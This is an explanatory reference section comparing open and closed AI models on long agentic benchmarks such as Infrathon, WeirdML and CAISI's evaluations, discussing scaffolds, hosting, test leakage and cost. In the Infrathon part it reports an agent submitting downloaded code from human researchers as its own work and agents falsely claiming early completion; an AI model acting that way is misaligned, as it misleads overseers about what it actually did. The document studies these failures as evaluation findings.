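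*SecondChance* (2026), a harder test, starts agents at points where something has already gone wrong, and it found that nearly all models recover badly. Even when the researchers supplied a repair plan, agents recovered completely in only 72 of 1,437 runs, or 5%. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest rate in any one environment, at 34%, but Gemma-4-31B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, did best in another, at 24%. Fixing the original error often wasn't enough. Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors in one environment but never completed a recovery there. In a third environment, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the error in place, so some mistakes don't affect the outcome.

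### Losing the place as the text grows

Agents read and write more as a task goes on, and this makes them less reliable even when the work stays simple. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) gave open models long lists and tables and asked for a simple operation on every entry, such as adding up some numbers or sorting a few codes. As the combined length of input and output grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the share of correct entries, averaged over seven models, fell by 63%.

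| Model | Total parameters | Accuracy at 4,000 tokens | Accuracy at 128,000 tokens | Flawless documents at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | not given | 91% | 55% | 41 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 88% | 44% | 11 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | not given | 41% | 2 of 240 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 71% | 14% | 0 of 240 |
| Falcon-H1 | 34 billion | 72% | 4% | 0 of 240 |

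Model size affected accuracy less than one might expect. The larger Qwen model was only three points more accurate than the smaller one on the longest documents, and Nemotron 3 Super did far worse than the small Qwen model despite having more than three times as many parameters. But the larger Qwen model produced 11 documents without errors, while the smaller one produced two. If someone has to redo every document that contains an error, this difference matters more than the three-point gap in accuracy.

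The errors were also far from independent. A document can contain hundreds or thousands of entries. If DeepSeek V4 Flash had made mistakes at random at its lowest average error rate, about 4% on the arithmetic lists, it would have completed a 200-entry document without error about once in 3,000 attempts. In fact, about one document in six was flawless. Its mistakes were concentrated in certain documents, as failures on METR's suite are concentrated in certain tasks. When models made mistakes, they often performed the right operation on the wrong material, such as correctly sorting codes that weren't on that line.

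Willette and colleagues turned off written reasoning wherever they could, which probably made the losses larger than they would be in normal use. They also left closed models out of the results because in trial runs these models often refused the task or stopped early. The study shows that open models become less reliable as tasks get longer, but not whether they decline more than closed models do.

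### Closed models decline steeply too

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested two closed models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, on tasks that they lengthened in a controlled way. They added necessary steps to database and operating-system tasks, and joined several web tasks or several simulated robot tasks into one. Both models' performance fell sharply as tasks got longer in all four areas, so such a fall does not by itself show that a model is weak or open.

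If every step is equally reliable, the success rate should drop by the most percentage points with the first added steps and by fewer with later ones. Wang and colleagues generally found that success rates held up at first and then collapsed. This suggests that each step became less reliable as the tasks grew, although the later extensions of the tasks may simply have added more steps or harder ones.

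Some of the failures would almost never happen in a short task. One agent filtered a shop's listings to show only new items, but after browsing for a long time it added a renewed item to the basket, even though the instruction to buy a new one was still in its context. A model's accuracy on single steps doesn't measure how often it will make this kind of mistake.

Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling up models is unlikely to be enough, and recommend better planning, checking and memory. Their failure counts make those reasonable things to work on. But they compared two models of undisclosed size, both from 2025, so they did not test what scaling can do.

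In three of the four areas, the two models' scores also moved closer together once both had collapsed. Two models will tie on a test if every task is too hard for both, just as they will if every task is easy, so comparing their long-task ability requires tasks that at least one of them can often finish.

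## Results on long software and research projects

By early 2026, open models had nearly caught up with closed ones on short software repairs, and a small model was not far behind. On longer work, open models' results are mixed and mostly worse. The longest comparison below gave agents up to 24 hours per task, and closed models won 24 of the 25 tasks, but the open models tested were light versions rather than the strongest available. Hardly any of the longer tests include a model that fits on a single graphics card.

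### From short repairs to longer software work

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real program's code and a bug report. The agent changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the bug is fixed and everything else still works. Most of these fixes would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. *The November Revolution* reports scores of 79.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 77.4% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Within a few months, MiniMax's open model M2.5 scored 80.2%. In April 2026, Alibaba's small model Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2%, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro five months earlier.

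This is good evidence that a small model can do useful software work at a level that only frontier models had reached until recently. But frontier models had improved by April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which CAISI later measured at 89.6%. In the same tests, CAISI measured GLM-5.2, an open model that is newer and much larger than Qwen3.6-27B, at 75.3%. If a 27-billion-parameter model can outscore GLM-5.2, either the Qwen score came from a more favorable set-up than CAISI's, or the test no longer separates strong coding models very well.

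Longer software tasks give less consistent results. On CAISI's private PortBench, where an agent rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as the closed models. But by Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3 scored three times as high as GPT-5.5 on SWE-Marathon. scaling01 considers SWE-Marathon one of the more informative of Moonshot's tests because of the scope of its tasks, and concludes that Kimi K3 codes about as well as the US frontier models of July 2026. Kimi K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out 49 days earlier, on 30 of Moonshot's 35 tests. scaling01 doesn't think this makes Kimi K3 the better model overall, because 24 of the 35 tests cover vision or agent work.

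Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, nearly tied with Claude Opus 5.5 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Yet it trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

### Infrathon: up to a day of work on AI infrastructure

One of the stronger claims of parity is about GPU kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on a graphics card. scaling01 puts Kimi K3 at the frontier with Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well models write these kernels. The tasks are short. In KernelBench's own study of repeated attempts, a model gets ten calls, with feedback on how its code ran. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 or 24 hours for the same kind of work and for larger projects that build on it.

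Infrathon has 25 tasks, all about training or running AI models more efficiently. In eleven of them, the agent has 12 hours to speed up a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The other tasks have a 24-hour limit. Five of these concern one component of a larger program, and nine concern a complete training run or service. In one component task, the agent has to decide which parts of a model's stored data about a long text can be discarded, before it is known what questions will be asked about the text. Several of the largest tasks come fairly close to replicating a research paper, because the agent implements a published training method and applies it to a small model. Its score is how much that model improves per hour of training.

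The hours are the agent's working time, not the time a person would need for the tasks, so they aren't directly comparable to METR's time horizons.

An agent writes code, tries it on public tests and submits it. A checker, an AI agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, rejects code that breaks the rules of the task. A separate environment then runs private tests and reports the score. The agent can keep improving and resubmitting its code until time runs out, and its best valid score counts. If it tries to stop early, the scaffold prompts it to continue. Most scores, such as calculations per second, have no fixed upper limit, and small improvements count, so models are less likely to tie just because a task is too easy or too hard for all of them.

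Because the tasks use different units, Hu and colleagues ranked the six models on each task and averaged the ranks. A rank score of 100 means a model came first on every task, and 0 means it came last on all of them. The average places below follow from the rank scores.

| Model | Weights | Rank score | Average place | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 91.2 | 1.4 | 17 |
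| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 75.2 | 2.2 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | 54.4 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | open | 40.8 | 4.0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 30.4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | open | 8.0 | 5.6 | 0 |

All three closed models finished above all three open ones. But Qwen 3.8 Flash finished closer to GPT-6.1 Sol than Sol did to GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between closed and open models is no larger than the gaps among the closed models. Qwen also came first on one task, which was to write a program that schedules many coding agents sharing one model. Its program completed 154.3 valid steps a minute, compared with 151.2 for Claude's, but this 2% lead comes from one run each and could easily be chance. GLM 5.3 Flash came last on most tasks, as it did in the six-stage command-line test by Huang and colleagues.

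Ranks don't show how large the differences are. On one matrix-multiplication task, Qwen's code reached 296 trillion operations per second and GLM's reached 118, although GLM took almost twice as many actions. On 15 of the 25 tasks, the open model that wrote the most text scored best of the three, and on 12, the one that took the most actions did. Chance would give about eight in each case, so persistence probably helps a little, but many runs with a lot of text or actions still ended badly.

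### What the extra hours changed

After a quarter of the time budget, GPT-6 Astra led Claude by 84.0 to 79.2 in rank score. By the halfway point Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0, and the order of all six models was the same at every later point that Hu and colleagues checked. A test that ended after a quarter of the time would therefore have ranked the wrong model first. The open models neither rose nor fell in the ranking during the second half, which is mild evidence against the idea that open models fall further behind the longer they work, at least over 12 to 24 hours.

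The best score rose in the second half of 135 of the 150 runs, with a median gain of about 3%. Qwen's median gain was 10.8%, more than four times that of either Claude or Astra. On a task to compress the data a video model stores while running, Qwen made no progress for almost seven hours and then raised its best score from 6.05 to 8.58. Qwen may have gained more because its early code was worse and left more to fix, so it might not have overtaken the closed models even with another day. Still, a light open model can evidently keep making progress for most of a day if the scaffold prevents it from stopping.

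On the same video task, Claude compressed the data by a factor of about 20, compared with about 7 for the method human researchers had published, and with better picture quality. The human method rounds the leftover data one value at a time, while Claude first transformed the data to concentrate the information in fewer values and then used shorter codes for common values. To match the frontier, an open model would have to produce this kind of result, which is harder than reproducing known work.

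Hu and colleagues also tested whether several short runs can replace a long one, which matters to anyone hoping to make up for a weaker model with more attempts. On six tasks, they compared one full-length run by Claude or Astra with the best of four runs a quarter as long. The best short run averaged 102.6% of the long run's score on single operations and 77.3% on complete systems. Larger projects seem to need sustained work that restarting can't replace. However, the comparison covered only two tasks of each kind and two closed models, and a weaker model that tends to get stuck might benefit more from a fresh start.

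### How the agents went wrong

Open and closed models made many of the same mistakes. Hu and colleagues describe five submissions that the checker rejected: two from Claude, two from DeepSeek and one from GLM. In one, Claude downloaded part of the human researchers' video compressor and submitted it as its own work. Qwen compared 20 versions of a program before discovering that every trial had run the same stored copy. GLM changed one function and then tested a different one with the same name.

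Some agents also reported that they had finished too early. When the scaffold made them continue, GLM improved its score on one task by 25%, DeepSeek improved on another by 14% and Astra on a third by 7%. These are selected cases, so they don't show which models stop early most often. If open models stop early more often, they would have scored even further behind frontier models with a scaffold that didn't make agents continue.

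Infrathon is better evidence about light open models than about open models in general. "Flash" in a model's name usually means a faster, cheaper version, and the test included neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Fable 5.2, so it left out the top model on each side. Each model also ran each task only once, and the open models ran in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, which may suit OpenAI's own models better.

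The most useful addition would be to run Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro on the 11 single-operation tasks. Kimi K3 matches frontier models on short kernel tasks, so this would show fairly directly whether that parity holds over 12 hours of similar work. Based on the hardware Hu and colleagues list, it would take about 430 hours of GPU time, plus the cost of the model itself.

### Unusual machine-learning problems

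WeirdML tests research on a smaller scale. In one task, a model gets 1,000 sets of 512 points. Some of the points in each set trace one of five shapes and the rest are noise, and the model has to write a program that learns to recognise the shapes in new sets. It has five attempts, each a single script that must finish within two minutes on one graphics card. The model sees the output and score from each attempt before it tries again, and its best attempt counts.

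*WeirdML Time Horizons* puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon on these problems at about 38 hours. Nobody timed people on the problems. Instead, the test's creator asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would take, and their answers sometimes differed more than tenfold. The creator's own estimates for three of the tasks were three to eight times lower. Scaling the time horizon down by the same factor would put Opus 4.6 at roughly 5 to 13 hours, compared with the 12 hours that METR measured. The estimated doubling time of 4.8 months is more reliable than the 38-hour figure.

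WeirdML tasks take people a long time, but a model writes at most five scripts for each one. The benchmark is therefore a good test of insight into unfamiliar data but provides little evidence about whether a model can stay on task for hundreds of steps.

Open models did badly on it in 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model had matched o1-preview 11 months after OpenAI released it. DeepSeek-R1 and its May update both fell short, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 did only about as well as DeepSeek. On METR's tasks, by contrast, R1 had matched o1-preview after four months.

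The gap in task length may have been less unusual. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a WeirdML horizon of 14.5 hours, compared with 6.2 hours for o1-preview. If the best open model was below o1-preview, GPT-5's horizon was at least 2.3 times as long as the open model's, which is compatible with the threefold leads METR measured at the time. These results are more than a year old, and the open models of 2026 may have done much better.

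The lag could be longer because of what developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that WeirdML gives models no external tools and that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without them. It suggests this may be why progress on WeirdML has not sped up as it has elsewhere. If open developers with less compute concentrate even more on popular kinds of task, they would fall further behind on a test like this one. This explanation is plausible, but the 2025 comparison covers too few models to test it.

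The type of difficulty also matters. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon for reaching very high scores on WeirdML than for reaching moderate ones, even though the human times already allow for the extra work. WeirdML's creator suggests that some tasks take people a long time because they need a lot of routine code, and others because they need one good idea. AI has a much bigger advantage on the routine code.

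### Where frontier models themselves fall short

Work that depends on judgement is still hard for the best closed models. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America links this weakness to training. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thinks understanding this more fully will take much more work.

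Frontier models have done poorly at designing evaluations, so a research group currently gains little on that part of the work by paying for one. This could change soon, since METR's rating of the best models on this task rose within a year.

The shortfall that Naam found in OpenAI's own work also appears at Google. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the shortfall is similar at both companies, it is less likely to come from the way OpenAI collects its data.

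### Where parity holds, and for which models

There is good evidence that large open models match recent closed ones on short repairs, and some evidence that they do on GPU kernels and command-line work. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro don't match them on rewriting whole programs, and the light open models in Infrathon are clearly behind on day-long engineering. For small models, there is no good evidence on tasks longer than those in SWE-bench Verified, where Qwen3.6-27B matched a frontier model that was five months old.

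Evaluators have practical reasons for leaving small models out of longer tests. METR re-measured only 14 of 33 earlier models for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), partly because some of the others had been too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend. This makes sense for tracking the frontier, but people who want to run a model on their own machine still don't know how well it would handle long tasks.

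Cost is the other obstacle. Infrathon avoids the expense of timing people on long tasks, but its 150 runs had a budget of 11,376 GPU hours, or about 1,900 per model.

In Infrathon, small models appear only as material for the agents to work on. The agents train Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, speed up one with 8 billion, and schedule requests to Qwen3.6-27B. Hu and colleagues have released the tasks and code, so someone else could test Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen4-35B-A3B as the agent. This would cost almost as much as testing a frontier model, because running and scoring the agent's code would still take the same 1,900 hours.

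## Making the comparison fair: budgets, tools, hosting and leaked tests

An evaluator's choices can change the measured gap between an open model and the frontier by as much as the gap itself. Leaked test questions usually make small and open models look closer to the frontier than they are, while poor hosting and an unfamiliar scaffold make them look further away. Spending limits can favour either side. These errors partly offset one another, but they may not cancel out.

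### Leaked and over-practised tests

Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data. Even without a leak, a developer can train a model on very similar tasks, which raises its score more than its general ability. A LessWrong study tried to measure the effect using nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It estimated that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

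The study sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. The gap at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model reaching it. For example, o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed some of them in January 2025, so the gap at each of those is 4.3 months. The authors dropped a threshold if a model missing from the data would probably have reached it first. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the authors overruled some of them. About 110 gaps remained.

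This method gives longer gaps than the one behind the lags earlier in this reference. If an open model raises the best open score from 20% to 45%, the study records how long ago closed models passed 25%, 30% and each later threshold up to 45%. Closed models passed the lower thresholds earlier, so the average gap is longer than the new model's lag at 45%. The eight to ten months therefore can't be compared directly with Raschka's 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

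The difference between public and private tests is more informative, but leaks and practice may not explain all of it. The private tests cover different subjects, and all three benchmarks in the study's reasoning category, where open models were furthest behind, are private. Some private tests have also leaked to closed developers. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and questions from the ARC-AGI tests have been sent to companies' servers, which could make closed models look better than they are. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models, so one of them is more likely to cross a threshold by luck. All of this could inflate the gap on private tests. The authors still suspect that the gap on real work is even larger, because big closed companies have more varied data and more customer feedback, but they call this speculation.

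Open models can also trail frontier models on public tests. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a public test of knowledge, scoring 89.3 to GPT-5's 89.8. But on Cybench, a public set of security tasks for agents, it scored 40.0 to GPT-5's 73.5. Secret questions therefore can't be the only reason open models nearly match frontier models on some tests and trail them on others.

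Outright false scores seem to be rare. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA results with its independent runs, most agreed closely. The bigger problem is that developers choose which tests to report. A model that does well on the reported tests but much worse on a private test of the same skill was probably trained too heavily for the reported ones.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The same disagreement arose over a single model in spring 2026. By DeepSeek's own results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

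CAISI combined its tests with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

The fit estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain every success and failure. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because shared tasks put them on one scale. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and set the scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds of success on a typical task were therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's, and Opus 4.6's were about three times V4 Pro's.

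V4 Pro took nine of the tests. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, and the tests within each subject equally. The weights below assume that this rule applied only to those nine tests.

| Test | Subject | Weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF Archive | security | 20% | 32% (estimated) | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 20% | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench | software | 10% | 44% | 60% |
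| SWE-bench Verified | software | 10% | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | science | 10% | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | science | 10% | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | mathematics | 7% | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 7% | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 7% | 96% | 94% |

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that the first three tests produce most of the gap. The table supports this, since those three make up half the weight and V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the other six. CAISI also ran only part of CTF Archive on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, and it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public ranking. Brand and Lambert added that Epoch AI's index, which uses a similar statistical method on other tests, has shown a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1.

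But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it didn't pick these three to make DeepSeek look weak. PortBench is private, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions mostly are too, which makes them harder to practise for. The eight-month figure is a reasonable summary of this set of tests, but the separate scores are more useful to a reader who cares about one kind of work.

The other objection is to the scaffold, because CAISI ran its agents in a simple loop with a fixed token budget rather than in a product such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert point out that weak results on PortBench seem inconsistent with the conversion of Bun, a widely used programming tool, from one language to another with a million changed lines. This is better evidence that CAISI's absolute scores are too low than that its gap between open and closed models is too wide, since the closed models ran in the same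 loop. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than the benchmarks suggest, while Lambert thinks they are further behind.

CAISI doesn't seem to have replied directly. Its July report on GLM-5.2 left out ARC-AGI-2 and again used a simple loop for most agent tests. It found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Yet GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests in the report that both took, and GLM-5.2 led by seven points on the eighth. So small an advantage seems unlikely to explain the four-month gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The change of tests may explain some of it, so a lag estimated from any one report could easily be wrong by a few months.

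### Scaffold and tuning

Once the tests are fixed, the evaluator has to choose a scaffold, the software that the models run in. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI says the effect is larger for weaker models. If that holds generally, a poor scaffold widens the gap between small models and the frontier.

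The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a more extreme case. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, it scored 87.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in DeepSeek's own scaffold, 78.7% in an open-source scaffold that Artificial Analysis used, and 54.7% in one built by the testing company Vals AI. This 33-point spread is larger than most of the differences between models in this reference. DeepSeek's scaffold gave the model only a command line and a file editor, so a simple scaffold can work very well if it suits the model. DeepSeek has published the software, so others can check the result.

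Small details of how a model is called can affect its results a lot. After V4 Pro uses a tool, later requests must include its reasoning, or DeepSeek's servers reject them. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one most evaluators use.

An evaluator can give every model the same scaffold, or give each model the one that suits it best. A shared scaffold is simpler and easier to reproduce, and Epoch AI considers it good enough for comparing models. Using the best scaffold for each model is closer to what customers do, but it is fair only if the evaluator puts similar effort into every model. In 2025 METR spent one working day tuning its set-up for each DeepSeek and Qwen model, which probably favoured the closed models, though nobody knows by how much. METR now chooses among its own scaffolds and products such as Claude Code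 and Codex.

A poor fit between a model and its scaffold often shows in the record of a run. If the model calls nonexistent tools, formats commands incorrectly or loses its own reasoning between steps, it may do much better in a different scaffold. If it uses its tools correctly but still writes a program that doesn't work, changing the scaffold is less likely to help.

### Hosting

Customers can get a closed model only from its developer or an approved partner, but dozens of companies may run the same open model, and their versions can differ. A host may store the parameters with less precision to save memory, cut answers short or make mistakes. Private tests protect best against leaks, but evaluators who use them, such as METR, often can't use the developer's own servers because they need a host that keeps no copy of the questions. This makes private tests the most exposed to bad hosting.

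Epoch AI ran the same open models on GPQA Diamond through many hosts. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on the best hosts and under 40% on the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished answers, others rejected requests when they were too busy, and one ignored the setting for how much a model should reason. In this experiment Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers, which it normally avoids when it publishes scores, so the worst results overstate how much a bad host would lower the score in a careful evaluation. Epoch AI also found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 worse than the established Qwen3. This is a particular problem for claims of parity, because people usually make them in the first weeks after a release.

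Hosting had not improved everywhere by August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) began to compare hosts with its own copies of the official weights. On hard academic questions, the most restrictive hosts of GLM-5.2 scored at most half as much as the reference copy because they cut off the model's reasoning. On a test of tool use, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis repeats each test three or ten times (*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*), so random variation is unlikely to explain the largest differences.

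Errors in tool use do more harm on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose a model gets 99.5% of steps right and any error is fatal. It then has an even chance of finishing a task of 138 steps. If its host also spoils one step in a hundred, its reliability falls to about 98.5% per step, and it has an even chance of finishing only 46. On single questions, the same fault would lower its score by about one percentage point. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, makes a similar point about tool errors and says that differences between the official Kimi service and other hosts are widespread. Moonshot has an interest in saying so, but the independent tests support the claim.

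In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that the same open model can also differ between hosts in context window, speed and supported features. They didn't measure answer quality, but a context window that is too short for the task can make an agent fail however good the model is.

CAISI, which hosted GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro itself, checked its set-up by reproducing the developers' scores on GPQA Diamond and, for GLM-5.2, on a mathematics test. This rules out major errors, but a fault in tool calls or very long sessions might not show up on these tests. The gap on PortBench was large even with careful hosting, so hosting can't explain all of the difference between private and public results.

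Most evaluators can't afford to run a large model themselves. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that free weights don't make such a model cheap to run, and proposes testing a host from outside by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) audited five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and found that some differed greatly from the reference, but a harmless change in how a host formats conversations can also cause large differences. A small model is easier to check because an evaluator can run a trusted copy on a single graphics card.

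### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

An evaluator also has to set a budget for each agent, and the usual choice is **equal tokens**. CAISI allowed each agent a million weighted tokens on PortBench and half a million on SWE-bench Verified. It counted each token the model wrote as one and each new token it read as 0.23, then added 0.02 for every input token, whether new or reread. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 100,000 new ones, but rereads its notes so often that its total input reaches 5 million, would use 200,000 + 23,000 + 100,000 = 323,000 weighted tokens.

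A strict token limit favours models that need few tokens and hurts a small model whose main advantage is that it can use many more. A very loose limit has the opposite effect. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot ran its benchmarks at maximum effort, and that Kimi K3 typically used far more tokens than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did on similar tests. Kimi K3's scores may be genuine, but they don't show that it could match those models with the same number of tokens.

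If many runs reach the token limit without finishing, the limit is probably too low. METR gave the two DeepSeek-R1 models 8 million tokens per run and the other four open models 2 million, and expected only Qwen2.5-72B to gain much from more. That model's host was too unreliable for longer runs, so its time horizon of five minutes may understate its ability.

Comparing models at **equal cost** is more useful to a buyer. Artificial Analysis estimates the cost of one task on its Intelligence Index from token prices and the number of tokens each model uses. The July figures below come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The August figures come from *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, except for GLM-5.2's, which is from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GLM-5.2*.

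| Model | Weights | Cost per task in July 2026 | Later cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | $0.21 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | open | – | $0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | open | – | $0.25 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $0.32 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | closed | – | $0.40 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $0.94 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $1.04 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $2.75 | – |

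The cheapest model in the table is closed. GPT-5.6 Luna and the open models V4 Flash, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 all scored 52 or 53 on the index, but Luna cost less than the other three after OpenAI cut its prices. Kimi K3 cost about a third as much as Claude Fable 5 and scored three points less, but GPT-5.6 Sol cost only slightly more than Kimi K3 and scored two points higher. These prices also go out of date quickly. In November, Artificial Analysis found that Meta's new Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task.

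The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a long task. In the spring, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million new input tokens for V4 Pro, more than twice what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.4 mini. But for input that its servers had already processed, DeepSeek charged only 1.45 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI charged 7.5 cents. Output cost $3.48 per million tokens with V4 Pro and $4.50 with GPT-5.4 mini. At those prices, the agent in the example above would cost less with V4 Pro (about 94 cents) than with GPT-5.4 mini (about $1.34), because most of its input is text that the servers have already processed. CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

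CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, as AISI did in its security tests. This leaves out what each model spends on failed attempts, which favors the model that fails more often. For example, a model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success. One that costs 40 cents per attempt and succeeds 15% of the time costs $2.67 per success, before the cost of checking the results.

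Giving models **equal time** suits urgent work, and Infrathon did this for its day-long projects. It favours fast models, which are often small, but speed depends heavily on the host. In Li and colleagues' sample, choosing the best available host raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average speed by about 90% over the official service. A similar choice cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 38%. METR doesn't report how long its agents take, because the times vary so much with the host and set-up.

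### Running a cheaper model twice

The earlier suggestion that two runs of a cheaper model could match one run of a better model is a claim about equal money. In general, if each run succeeds with probability p and the n runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 30% chance of completing a task in one run, it has a 51% chance of completing it at least once in two independent runs (1 − 0.7²). At July's prices, someone could run Kimi K3 almost three times for the cost of running Claude Fable 5 once.

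The formula assumes the model has the same 30% chance of passing every task. Suppose instead that it always passes 20% of tasks, passes another 20% half the time and always fails the remaining 60%. Its average on a single run is still 30%, but a second run raises that to only 35%, and more runs can't raise it above 40%. The gain from a second run is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, where p is the model's chance of passing a given task. The gain is largest for tasks the model passes about half the time, and zero for tasks it always passes or always fails.

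Real agents look more like the second case. In tests by METR, GPT-5 had mixed results, passing some runs and failing others, on only about a third of the tasks close to its 50% time horizon. If it passed half its runs on those tasks, a second run would raise its success rate from 50% to about 58%, whereas the formula predicts 75%. Across Nguyen and Fithian's 26 models, only 17% of model–task pairs had mixed results, so a second run would add at most about four percentage points to the overall rate. The true gain is probably somewhat larger, because a model that fails a task six times might still pass on the tenth attempt.

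Someone also has to recognise the successful run. Choosing between two results at random gives a correct one 30% of the time, the same as a single run. Suppose a checker approves every correct result but also one wrong result in five, and the user accepts the first result it approves. If the two runs are independent, the user gets a correct result about 47% of the time and a wrong one about 22% of the time. Repeated runs suit software with thorough tests, where checking is quick and reliable, better than research plans, which are harder to check. Repetition also helps little when a failed attempt does damage.

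If a cheap model sometimes completes a task and the result is easy to check, a few extra runs may still be the best use of the money. But a fair comparison has to include the cost of the checks, and it should let the frontier model retry too.

### Reading a claim of parity

In August, Willison (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GPT-5.6 Luna had the same score, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have about 28 and 63 times as many parameters as Qwen, scored one point higher. This is one of the most striking results for a small model, and a good one to try these questions on.

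1. Which model did it match? GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the cheapest models on the index, and the best closed models scored about 11 points more than Qwen.
2. Did both models take the same version of the test? Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of the tests in its index, so this 52 can't be compared with the 25 that Qwen4-35B-A3B scored in December.
3. How long were the tasks? The index mixed work on a command line with single science questions, so a tie on it is weak evidence about a day's work.
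4. Could the developer have practised on the questions? Some of them, including GPQA Diamond, are public. A private test of the same skill would be better evidence.
5. Which scaffold did each model use, and how much effort went into tuning it? A lead of ten points can disappear in another scaffold.
6. Who hosted the open model, and did anyone compare that host with a trusted copy, including on tool use?
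7. What did each model spend in tokens, money and time, counting its failures?
8. How many attempts did each model get, and how did the evaluator choose which one to count?

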